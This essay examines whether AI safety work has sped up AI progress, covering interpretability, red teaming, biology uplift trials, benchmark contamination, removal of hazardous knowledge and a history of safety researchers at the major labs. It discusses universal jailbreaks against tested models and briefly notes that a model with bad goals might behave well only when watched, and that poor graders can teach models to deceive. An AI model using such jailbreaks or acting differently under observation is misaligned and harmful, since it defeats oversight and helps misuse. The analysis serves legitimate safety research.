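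The ambitious goal of understanding a whole network looks much further away. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders, which try to separate a model's internal activity into readable concepts, were worse than ordinary probes at recognising unfamiliar kinds of harmful requests, and it cut back its work on them. The team's leader, Neel Nanda, said later that year that the most ambitious vision of the field was probably dead, and the team turned to problems where it could measure progress on real models. Work on the ambitious goal continues, but the measurable benefits so far have come mostly from simple tools.

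### The dispute over the track record

Some researchers argue that interpretability has had almost no capability externalities. One commenter on the case study wrote in 2023 that other researchers had credited interpretability for advances before, but that no real advance of this kind had held up as models grew. The hybrid models weaken that argument, since they descend partly from Mamba. Defenders of the argument can still reply that interpretability's contribution was small and easy to replace, and the evidence mostly supports them.

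The same commenter pointed out that this record is limited evidence, because so few capability ideas last that we learn little from each failure. A single success could still matter a great deal. Comparing models before and after a technique is applied would not help either, because the induction heads paper did not change any model.

Another, more pessimistic commenter argued that any insight into how models work can serve safety or capabilities, but that capability researchers will benefit first because there are more of them and their problems are easier. H3 fits this argument, since a team improving architectures used the finding within a year. The commenter therefore wanted interpretability researchers to concentrate on models' values, where insights are harder to use for anything else.

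More users do not necessarily mean larger gains, however. A reply in the same discussion noted that one more solution may add very little to a problem that is easy because it has many, while a single insight could help enormously with alignment if it is hard because nobody has a workable approach. In the case of H3, capability researchers already had other routes to the same result, so the finding made little difference to them. This could change if, as a commenter on another post suggested, rising training costs make trial and error less practical and lead researchers to look harder for ideas in interpretability.

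Nate Soares, who supports interpretability research, wrote in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023) that he thought the field was not yet close to insights that would greatly improve capabilities, and that it needed to grow. But he expected that if researchers ever understood models well enough to make a real difference to safety, they would find serious capability improvements first, and would have to start working in private before then. On this view, a harmless record doesn't show that later work will be harmless, because it may only mean that the field hasn't succeeded yet.

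One commenter replied that interpretability consists largely of tools, which improve only when many people use them. The commenter would rather have capabilities arrive six months earlier, with everyone able to look inside their models, than have neither. That preference depends on the tools being good enough to catch a dangerous model, and on six months being roughly the right estimate of the speedup.

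The results from 2025 and 2026 do not yet test Soares's warning. Probes and targeted training have improved safety with little measured effect on capabilities, but they don't require the deep understanding he had in mind. If Nanda is right that such understanding is out of reach, the danger Soares described may never occur, but safety researchers also won't get the main benefit they hoped for.

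## Red teaming and tests of dangerous capabilities

Most safety testers judge a model by what it does, unlike interpretability researchers, who look inside it. In red teaming, people attack a system to find faults, such as jailbreaks. In dangerous-capability testing, they measure how well a model can perform tasks that might cause great harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. Neither activity changes the model, so any side effect comes from what people do afterwards. Attackers can use the faults that red teams publish. Companies can build better products with the methods that testers use to draw out a model's full ability. Developers can train their models to do well on the tests. Where anyone can estimate these effects, they look small so far. Testing has also led companies to add safeguards.

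### Published faults and attackers

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested more than 30 leading models. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its experts found a universal jailbreak, which works on many kinds of harmful request, in every system whose safeguards they tested. The jailbroken answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

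Publishing a jailbreak lets more people use a model's existing capabilities but doesn't add to them, so it affects misuse more than the pace of AI. It can also save an attacker time. With one model, an institute expert needed only 10 minutes to find a publicly known weakness and use it to get answers about biological misuse. With another model, released six months later, the same task took more than seven hours and required a new attack. The second model also had better safeguards, so the 40-fold difference overstates how much time publication saves.

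A published jailbreak for an open-weight model gives people little that they didn't have, because they can already cheaply remove the model's training to refuse. This makes publishing the jailbreak less dangerous than it might seem, given that a company can fix a fault in a model that runs on its own computers but can't recall an open-weight model that people have downloaded.

### Measuring uplift

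The harm from a jailbreak also depends on how useful the answers are. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, point out that red teams usually stop once a model has produced harmful content, and rarely check what a motivated person could have done with a search engine. They recommend measuring uplift, the extra ability that a model gives people beyond what ordinary tools already provide. Their measure is

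*U* = (performance of people with the model) / (performance of people with ordinary tools).

If 30 percent of people succeed with the model and 20 percent without it, *U* is 1.5. If nobody succeeds without it, the ratio has no finite value, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has given people a new ability. They also recommend testing the model alone, to see whether people add anything to its answers.

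*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial of this kind, which took place in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience. They had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these participants, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Nobody taught either group the techniques, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

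Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6 percent) without it, so *U* was 0.79. The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8 percent compared with 55.3 percent), although the difference could be due to chance. People in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Its 95 percent confidence interval for *U* runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent, and later calculated that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers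 tracked.

The models in the trial ran without safety classifiers, the programs that block dangerous exchanges, so participants had roughly the same access as a novice with a working jailbreak. In mid-2025, that access helped them only modestly, if at all.

That may no longer be true. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks for one of the tasks. Of the 60 people with AI who had requested materials for the task, 31 used the wrong materials or the wrong method in their last attempt. Twelve of the other 29 succeeded. Choosing materials required no manual skill, and the models had often given bad advice about it. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a repeat of the trial could find more uplift.

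Studies done on computers have already found much larger uplift. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The UK institute found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for producing a virus. An odds ratio like this looks larger than a ratio of success rates. If 20 percent of the internet group had written a feasible plan, 4.7 times the odds would put the AI group at 54 percent, and *U* would be 2.7. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing uplift figures from written tests and laboratory work, since a good plan is only part of the work.

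People can also get past a model's safeguards without published jailbreaks. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. Publishing a red team's findings makes little difference when safeguards are that weak. It matters more when a model has dangerous knowledge and strong safeguards, which is why the UK institute withholds the details of its high-risk tasks.

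### Reusing elicitation methods

Testers may underestimate what a model can do if they ask it a question only once, in plain words. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can by improving its instructions, giving it tools or letting it try again. Much of this work goes into the scaffold, the software that lets a model take many steps and use other programs.

Two weeks of intensive elicitation at the UK institute raised a leading model's score on a set of hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The institute's best scaffold reached a 25 percent success rate with about 13 percent of the text that an unimproved one used. The testers changed the agent's instructions, its tools and how it handled long tasks, as a company would to improve a coding assistant. A similar saving in a product would make every task several times cheaper without new training.

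*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 people, distinguishes between sharing a finding and sharing a method. Companies and countries may all benefit if one of them warns the others that a new system could help criminals, but methods for drawing out more dangerous abilities "could be sensitive to share". This distinction was made with danger in mind, but it also applies to ordinary capabilities, because a method that makes a model better at long hacking tasks may also make it better at long programming tasks.

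The clearest examples of reuse come from other tests. The UK institute publishes Inspect, a software framework for running evaluations. Zhang and colleagues used it to test models without human help, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes using it to measure programming ability. Testers also borrow from products, as when Epoch AI uses related software to run Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding products, Claude Code and Codex.

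This evidence is too limited to show how often elicitation methods end up in products. Reuse would be hard to see from outside, because the large AI companies employ both testers and product engineers and needn't publish their internal software. But outside developers were building better scaffolds anyway. In 2024, GPT-4's score on one set of programming tasks ranged from 2.7 percent with an early scaffold to 28.3 percent with a better one. Testers' methods are therefore fairly replaceable, since companies have a commercial reason to look for the same improvements.

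### GPQA

Developers who train a model on a test's own questions raise its score but hardly make it more capable, so the result is a misleading measurement rather than a capability externality. If they instead build training tasks that resemble the test, the model may become better at that whole kind of work.

David Rein and others released GPQA in November 2023 for research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. It has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written so that people can't simply look up the answers. According to LabIndex, an online guide to benchmarks, experts with PhDs scored 65 percent and skilled non-experts with unlimited internet access scored 34 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent. Researchers can give non-experts an AI helper that is sometimes wrong and see how close the non-experts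 get to the experts' score. In 2024, Google DeepMind researchers used GPQA in experiments where AI systems debated before a weaker AI judge.

Companies adopted the test for a different purpose and began to quote scores on its hardest part, GPQA Diamond, when they released new models. The table shows the scores of OpenAI's models on GPQA Diamond and on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. The scores come from Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* and *SWE-bench Verified*, except for GPT-4o's programming score, which OpenAI measured with a different scaffold.

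| Model | GPQA Diamond | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30.6% | – |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 50.3% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 85.6% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.7% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.2% | 96.2% |

Vals AI, a benchmarking company, no longer runs either test on new models because the scores have saturated, meaning they are too close to the maximum to show which models are better. The practical maximum on GPQA Diamond is probably about 95 percent, since some of the questions are faulty.

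GPQA seems to have measured AI progress more than it influenced its direction. The largest jump in scores came with reasoning models, when OpenAI's o1 scored 73.2 percent. The same training also greatly improved performance in mathematics and programming, whereas training mainly for GPQA would have produced smaller gains in other areas. *Safetywashing* had already found that GPQA scores correlated closely with general capabilities.

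Companies had a reason to care about their GPQA Diamond scores. Anthropic claimed 65 percent for the Claude 3.5 Sonnet model it released in October 2024, while Epoch AI measured 55 percent, give or take 3 points. Epoch AI attributes such gaps to differences in how people run the test, so the gap is not evidence that Anthropic trained the model towards it. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, and either could have trained on similar science questions.

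Saturation has also made the test less useful for its original purpose. A model that scores 95 percent on the 198 Diamond questions gets only about ten wrong, so a non-expert can do very well by trusting it. Researchers can still have a model argue for wrong answers, but it now makes too few mistakes of its own to study.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has a stronger link to training. Academic researchers released the original SWE-bench in 2023. Each task gives a model a real problem report from an open-source Python project, and the model has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. OpenAI wanted to use the benchmark under its Preparedness Framework, a policy for tracking catastrophic risks, because a model that can do software engineering unaided might also be able to act autonomously in dangerous ways.

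The original SWE-bench made models look weaker than they were. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers checked 1,699 tasks for unclear instructions and unfair tests. Their reviews ruled out 68.3 percent of the tasks, and OpenAI chose 500 of the rest. With the best scaffold, GPT-4o scored 16 percent on the original and 33.2 percent on the new version. The model was the same, so the higher score came from better measurement, not a gain in capability.

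The new version became a standard part of model announcements. By February 2026, the best score was 80.9 percent, up from 74.9 percent six months earlier, and OpenAI had stopped reporting its own scores. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that its engineers re-examined 138 tasks that an earlier model had often failed and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 percent). Many of the hidden tests rejected correct solutions, for instance because they required a function name that was not in the instructions. OpenAI also tested leading models from Anthropic, Google and its own lab, and found that they could recite the official fix or the exact wording of some tasks.

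Scores kept rising, and by September 2026 Claude Opus 5 had reached 97 percent, failing only 15 of the 500 tasks. It must therefore have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI had judged faulty. A model can sometimes guess an unstated requirement from the way a project names things, but a success rate this high suggests that models had seen many of the answers.

A model's training data can include the answers without its developers having aimed at the test, because the tasks come from popular public code that developers would have used anyway. Other researchers did aim at this kind of task. In December 2024, Jiayi Pan and others published SWE-Gym, a collection of 2,438 automatically checkable tasks in the same format, for training coding agents, and used SWE-bench Verified to measure the improvement.

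SWE-bench therefore probably steered some work, and some of the resulting gains are real, though they may be smaller than the scores suggest. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review AI solutions that had passed the tests. The maintainers would have rejected many of them.

OpenAI's safety work deserves only a small share of the credit or blame for this. The original SWE-bench was already one of the most popular tests of its kind, and its creators had already supplied the format. Companies also had a strong commercial reason to improve their models' programming. Without the Verified version, developers would probably have trained on much the same tasks and measured their progress less accurately. OpenAI's most distinctive contributions were the cleaned-up task list and, with the original creators, software that made the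 test easier to run. These may have saved other teams some time, but nobody has measured how much.

### Safeguards and delays

Testing has had clearer effects on safety. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day but gave only Opus 4 its stricter level of protection, which included classifiers to block help with biological and other weapons. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's uplift trials contributed to the decision. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists uplift ratios of 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4. Opus 4 was also the more capable model overall, so Anthropic might have protected it more strictly even without the trials, but they gave the company a specific reason to do so.

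Red teams have helped companies find and fix weaknesses. The UK institute works with developers on this, and the rise from 10 minutes to seven hours came after several companies added extra layers of protection. Because more capable models are not noticeably harder to jailbreak, such gains must come mainly from deliberate work on safeguards. But the improvement is uneven. Safeguards against biological misuse are much stronger than those in most other areas, and simple attacks still work on some recent models.

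Tests can also delay a release. In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company was postponing an open-weight model to run more safety tests. It came out on 5 August, a few weeks later than planned. OpenAI had meanwhile trained a version of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that even this version was below its threshold for high risk. Delaying a model slows AI progress, the opposite of a capability externality, but a few weeks' delay to one model makes little difference to the field.

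A reassuring test result can make a model's release easier to justify. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial of whether the company's new model, Beam, would help a novice plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than Kimi K3 does. Kimi K3 is a sensible baseline because novices can already use it. But the trial involved no laboratory work and its results were not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence either way.

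Better trials take longer than companies usually allow between finishing a model and releasing it. In a commentary for METR (2026), one of the researchers behind the 153-person trial says it cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. The result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. But four new frontier models came out while the trial ran, and safeguards such as classifiers can take months to build. The researcher therefore advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed.

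## Removing hazardous knowledge from models

The techniques in the earlier cases drew attention partly because people suspected them of making AI more capable, so a fair test also needs a technique meant to make models worse at something. Removing hazardous knowledge is the clearest example. The aim is a model that knows little about, say, making dangerous viruses but is otherwise unchanged. Researchers have come close in small models by keeping the relevant biology out of the training data. Removing knowledge after training has worked much less well, and hacking is harder than biology to separate from useful skills.

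### Two ways to remove knowledge

In data filtering, a developer deletes text on a dangerous subject from the training data before training. In unlearning, the developer alters a model that has already learned the subject so that it performs badly on that subject and normally on others. Unlearning takes far less compute because it doesn't require training a new model.

Much of this research uses WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that Nathaniel Li and others published in 2024. The questions cover knowledge that is close to dangerous biology, chemistry and hacking but fairly harmless on its own. The same researchers introduced RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal activity when the model processes hazardous text. In Zephyr-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, RMU cut the biology score from 64 to 31 percent, where guessing would give 25. The score on MMLU, a test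 of general knowledge, fell only from 58 to 57. This was an early sign that a developer could lower WMDP scores with little loss of general capabilities, even though the two are closely correlated across models.

### Filtering out biology

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the leading filtering experiment. The team trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, with and without filters. The simplest filter deleted any document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178. A more selective filter used a small classifier to choose which of those documents to delete. Even the filter that used the most compute added less than 1 percent to the training compute.

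Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on WMDP's biology questions, without any knowledge of biology. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that never shows the model the options together and instead checks which answer it assigns the highest probability. Random guessing scores 25 percent on both versions.

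| Filter in main training / final stage | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, options hidden | Average of four general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None / none | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list / word list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list / word list and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Word list and classifier / same | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

With the options hidden, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. The filters seem to have had no clear effect on general capabilities in either direction. The general averages are higher in the last two rows, but this is weak evidence that filtering makes a model more capable. Almost all of the 1.8-point rise in the third row comes from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, while the MMLU score hardly moved.

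The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology. The filtered models resisted relearning it for all 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after training. Fine-tuning on general Wikipedia text disabled one of those methods but had no effect on the filtered models.

The attack took only about 17 hours on two chips, so a determined attacker could run it for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think good data would be harder to get than computing power, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. Filtered models can also use dangerous information that someone gives them, and they did well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. This matters less if the passage is easy to find, because a person could read it without the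 model's help.

Later work suggests that filtering becomes more effective in larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute, a compute-equivalent gain of 1/7,000 on medicine. Filtering also left the model near chance on medical exams and slightly worse at biology, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. Removing whole documents was equivalent to only about a 30-fold reduction in compute.

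### Why unlearned knowledge comes back

Further training can undo unlearning that looks just as precise. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) describes a test on Zephyr-7B of NPO, an unlearning method that trains a model to make unwanted text less likely. After unlearning, the model answered 26 percent of the WMDP biology questions correctly. Three rounds of retraining on the removed material raised the score to 51 percent, and using 60 examples raised it to 63 percent, almost exactly what Li and others had measured before any unlearning. With an extra defence that makes a model harder to retrain, the score after retraining with the same 60 examples was 36 percent.

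The likely reason is that most unlearning hides knowledge without erasing it. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes the problem to models learning to suppress the unwanted answers, so retraining only has to remove the suppression. A model whose training data was filtered has to learn the subject during retraining.

Experiments differ on how much more durable filtering is than unlearning. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) removed biology knowledge from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. Undoing the unlearning method RMU took 13 million tokens of retraining, while undoing filtering took 85 to 92 million, about seven times as many. In Rathi and Radford's largest model, undoing their best filter took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, but undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as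 many. Filtering was more durable in all three studies, but the size of its advantage probably depends on the subject, the filter and the unlearning method.

Some newer methods leave the model's weights unchanged and intervene only while it is running. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports that one of them lowered Zephyr-7B's WMDP hacking score from 43.1 to 26.5 percent and its MMLU score by less than a point. A company could use such a method on its own computers, but anyone running an open-weight model themselves could leave the step out.

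### Kimi K3.1 Pro

These experiments used models far weaker than the best ones available. Moonshot provided a rare comparison from near the frontier in October 2026, when it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company noticed the model getting better at hacking as training went on, and traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both before releasing the weights and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

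Moonshot's test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code that the model chooses. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
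| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

K3.1 Pro scored 9.5 points lower with the cuts than without them. Its score was still 47.7 points higher than K3's, but the increase would have been 57.2 points without the cuts, so they removed about a sixth of it. Someone who compared only K3 with its successor would conclude that the safety measure had failed or even backfired, although it had reduced hacking skill. The same kind of comparison could also lead someone to credit a safety technique with every improvement in the new model, including those it didn't cause.

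The reduction can also be measured in time. K3 came out on 16 July, 99 days before K3.1 Pro. If the score had risen steadily between the two, the cuts would have set it back by about 16 days. This is probably an underestimate, since a score usually rises more slowly as it approaches 100 percent. The cuts look more effective when measured by the failure rate, which doubled from 9.5 to 19 percent.

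One reason the effect was modest is that Moonshot made the cuts late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of K3 with much more training after the initial stage, so the cuts couldn't remove what K3 had already learned in pre-training. The other reason is that hacking relies mostly on general programming skills, which Moonshot wanted to keep. A model that can read a large program, work out why it fails and test a fix has most of the skills it needs to exploit a flaw, and deleting security lessons doesn't remove those skills.

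For an attacker, the best alternative to K3.1 Pro matters more than the version Moonshot kept back. DeepSeek's model already had the best score among the open models in this comparison, at 85.7 percent. Releasing the full version of K3.1 Pro would have raised that best score by 4.8 points, but the released version did not raise it. This fits Moonshot's stated aim of not pushing the frontier of hacking ability with open weights. However, Moonshot ran the test and chose the models in the comparison, and an attacker with suitable data could try to train the missing skill back in.

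### What removal costs

Defenders lose some of the same ability as attackers. A security team has to find a flaw before it can fix it, and Moonshot argues that open models help people check old software that rarely gets a security review. The cuts presumably made K3.1 Pro somewhat worse at this. The published comparison covers only exploits, so it does not show how much defenders lost or whether the model got worse at ordinary programming. Any loss in programming can't have been severe, since the released model came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents.

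Filtering biology has a similar drawback, which general benchmarks mostly don't measure. The word list that O'Brien and colleagues used includes "inactivated vaccine", "bioinformatics" and "memory b cells". In a test with a varied mix of documents, it caught 98 percent of the ones they wanted to remove, but 56 percent of the documents it flagged were false alarms. A model trained on data filtered this way might be a poor assistant to a vaccine researcher even if its average score looked normal.

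Developers may be able to avoid part of this loss by giving different users different models. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added a small removable module to the network for each sensitive subject. Text on virology always updates the virology module and only sometimes the rest of the network, so most of what the model learns about virology ends up in that module. The developer can switch the module on for a trusted laboratory and off for everyone else. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the method came close to matching separately filtered models. For five versions, it used a fifth of the compute needed to train the filtered models.

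The modular method also worked better than filtering when labels were missing, which is important because nobody can label a whole training set perfectly. With half the training text unlabelled, the filtered model did as well on the forbidden subjects as an ordinary model 85 percent of the way through its training, while the modular model did only as well as an ordinary model 60 percent of the way through.

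Shilov and colleagues used a related method and found that it slowed learning of general knowledge by 6 percent. At the sixfold annual rate of algorithmic progress, that is a delay of about 12 days. Unlike the techniques in earlier cases, this method slightly slowed capabilities instead of advancing them.

A larger effect could come from wider release. If removing a dangerous subject leads a company to publish weights it would otherwise have kept private, everyone gets the model's other abilities, and competitors can study the model and build on it. Roland and colleagues present wider release as a possible benefit of their method, since a developer could delete the sensitive modules before publishing a model. Whether it is a benefit overall depends on what else the model can do. In Moonshot's case, the cuts probably did not cause the release, because the company had already published K3's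 weights and routinely publishes its models. The effect would be greater at a company that kept a model closed mainly for fear of biological misuse.

Safety researchers who work on filtering training data seem to have borrowed more from capability research than they contributed to it. A classifier that finds dangerous text can be retrained to find useful text, which could help developers choose better training data, but capability researchers were already selecting data this way. O'Brien and colleagues started from a public dataset whose makers had used a model to select high-quality pages.

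### Knowledge, skills and goals

The filtering experiments are strong evidence that some safety techniques can work with little effect on general capabilities, at least in small models. Filtering greatly reduced one kind of knowledge and left broad test scores about the same. This worked because detailed facts about dangerous viruses appear in a small share of documents, and a model needs few of them for other tasks. There is also little commercial demand for such facts, so removing them does little to change a model's appeal to most customers.

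Separating an unwanted ability from useful ones gets harder the more they overlap, and hacking overlaps with programming much more than medicine does with biology. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as open questions whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without harming defensive work, and whether dangerous skills could emerge from harmless data, since models can sometimes infer things that no single document states. More capable models would presumably be better at such inference, which might offset the tendency of filtering to work better on larger models.

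Filtering may be less suited to removing goals than knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues point out that filtering out toxic text has worked less well than filtering out biology, and has sometimes made models easier to attack. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a few documents, but not for tendencies such as being rude or going along with harmful requests, which need no special facts. Deception is also a tendency. Stories, news and history are full of lying, and a model that had never read about it would struggle to recognise it in others. Training with poor graders can also teach a model to deceive, whatever its original data contained.

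Aligning a model also usually means adding something, such as the ability to follow instructions, which made InstructGPT more useful as well. Alignment is also harder to test than knowledge removal. A score near chance after heavy retraining is reasonable evidence that a model lacks a set of facts, but good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good goals, because a model with bad goals might behave the same way when watched.

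## Whether safety research as a whole has sped up AI

The AI safety movement could have sped up AI a great deal even if every estimate so far for particular techniques is right, because people who worried about AI did more than develop safety techniques. They also trained larger language models, persuaded colleagues that scale would work, and founded a company that now competes for the lead. There is good evidence about who did this work, but much weaker evidence about how much later it would have happened without them.

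### Ngo's history of three laboratories

The most detailed case for a large effect is *What just happened?*, which Ngo published in August 2026 after working at DeepMind and OpenAI. His history starts with GPT-1, mainly the work of OpenAI researchers Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever. Amodei then pushed the company to scale it up to GPT-2 and GPT-3. In 2019, he told the journalist Karen Hao that OpenAI wanted a model strong enough for people to have a meaningful conversation with it about human values. Irving, whose team had struggled to get models to follow instructions, remembers deciding to "just make the language models stronger". Amodei led the effort to scale GPT-3's training to 10,000 chips.

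DeepMind was slower to take an interest in language. The few people there who thought seriously about human-level AI mostly expected to reach it by training agents in virtual worlds. Ngo quotes the journalist Sebastian Mallaby, who thinks Irving's arrival from OpenAI "tipped the balance". Irving warned his new colleagues that they were behind, and argued that language already contains much of what people know about the world. In 2020, he and Jack Rae began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. He then led work on Sparrow, which Ngo considers important for the later development of Google's Gemini.

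Besides the idea of a helpful assistant, ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code, as Ngo understands it. A researcher on the team described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". Anthropic's first paper presented a general language assistant as a way to study alignment. Ngo objects that the company was building the thing it then proposed to align. *The Checklist*, an essay from inside Anthropic, gives the company's usual reason for staying near the frontier, which is that its safety work depends largely on "access to frontier technology".

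By the end of 2022, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had all built chat assistants with help from safety-minded researchers. Each group of researchers could say that someone else would have done the work anyway, but the most likely candidates were other safety-minded researchers, who could say the same. As in the earlier example of two teams that could each have produced an advance alone, each group could be right even if together they made a large difference. To show that the movement as a whole had little effect, one would have to show that people outside it would have done the same work about as soon.

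### What the record supports and what Ngo took back

The papers' author lists support the outline of this history. Amodei is an author of the GPT-2 paper and the last-named author of the GPT-3 and scaling laws papers. Irving is the last-named author of the Gopher and Sparrow papers. The last-named author is often a senior member of the team. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) confirms that Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI and did foundational work on RLHF. These sources don't show why people did the work. For motives and internal arguments, Ngo relies on his memory, private conversations and books by Hao and Mallaby.

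Ngo has already retracted one claim about motives. The first version of *What just happened?* cited the scaling laws paper as research that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back. Commenters replied that OpenAI had kept the paper private for about six months, and one had heard that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo explained that he had inferred Amodei's attitude from Amodei's role as team leader and senior author. Ngo also corrects Mallaby, who lists Christiano among the supporters of aggressive scaling. Christiano told Ngo that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2.

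Ngo also softened his position on RLHF. He accepted that InstructGPT's apparent hundredfold advantage in size could shrink a lot after allowing for its training on the raters' own preferences. He also moved a little towards seeing RLHF as a reasonable bet that looks bad only in hindsight, after learning that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading pessimist about alignment, had praised OpenAI's follow-up paper on summarising. These changes weaken his judgements of individuals more than his account of what they built.

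### The small-share argument

In his 2023 defence of RLHF, Christiano argued that safety researchers are too few, and too little focused on speed, to account for much of AI's progress. His argument also relies on diminishing returns, meaning that each extra person working on AI at the same time adds less than the last.

Some invented numbers show how strong this argument can be. Suppose that safety researchers are 2 percent of the field, that each adds half as much to capabilities as a typical researcher, and that progress rises with the square root of total effort. Removing them would cut effort by about 1 percent and progress by about 0.5 percent, a delay of about 18 days over ten years.

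This calculation treats researchers as interchangeable, which was a poor description of the field in 2019. Leike gave a talk at DeepMind that year arguing that human-level AI might be about six years away, and Ngo remembers almost nobody there being sympathetic except Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder. When so few people believe in an approach, one believer with a large training budget can matter far more than their share of the head count. Christiano accepts part of this argument. In the comments on his defence, he wrote that the big argument for a negative impact came from safety-motivated people helping to train language models, "not the RLHF stuff".

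The small-share argument has better evidence for single ideas, because safety-minded researchers sometimes kept quiet about ideas that others then published or built. According to Ngo, the pseudonymous researcher Janus knew about chain-of-thought prompting more than a year before it became common, but did not publicise it widely. A commenter who worked on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team recalls urging EleutherAI, an open research group, to keep quiet about it too. Google researchers published the method in 2022 anyway, and the commenter is now unsure whether the silence made any difference. At a retreat in early 2023, Jan Kulveit's research group in Prague discussed giving models room to think and better software for acting as agents. The group did not publish these ideas, and companies developed them anyway.

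These cases suggest that others soon find such ideas, although keeping quiet may have delayed this a little. Scaling up GPT-3 was different because it took a large budget and an organisation willing to spend it.

### Counting techniques or people

Much of the disagreement comes from what each side counts. Christiano's argument for a small share is about safety research, while Ngo's history covers any work by safety-minded people.

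| Work | Connection to safety | A safety technique? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and GPT-3 | Amodei defended the scaling partly as a help to alignment | No |
| Scaling laws paper | Amodei led the team | No |
| WebGPT | Several researchers joined because they hoped it would make models more honest | Partly |
| Gopher | Irving began it with Rae | No |
| Sparrow | Irving led it, using RLHF | Yes |
| Founding of Anthropic | The founders wanted to combine frontier models with safety research | No |

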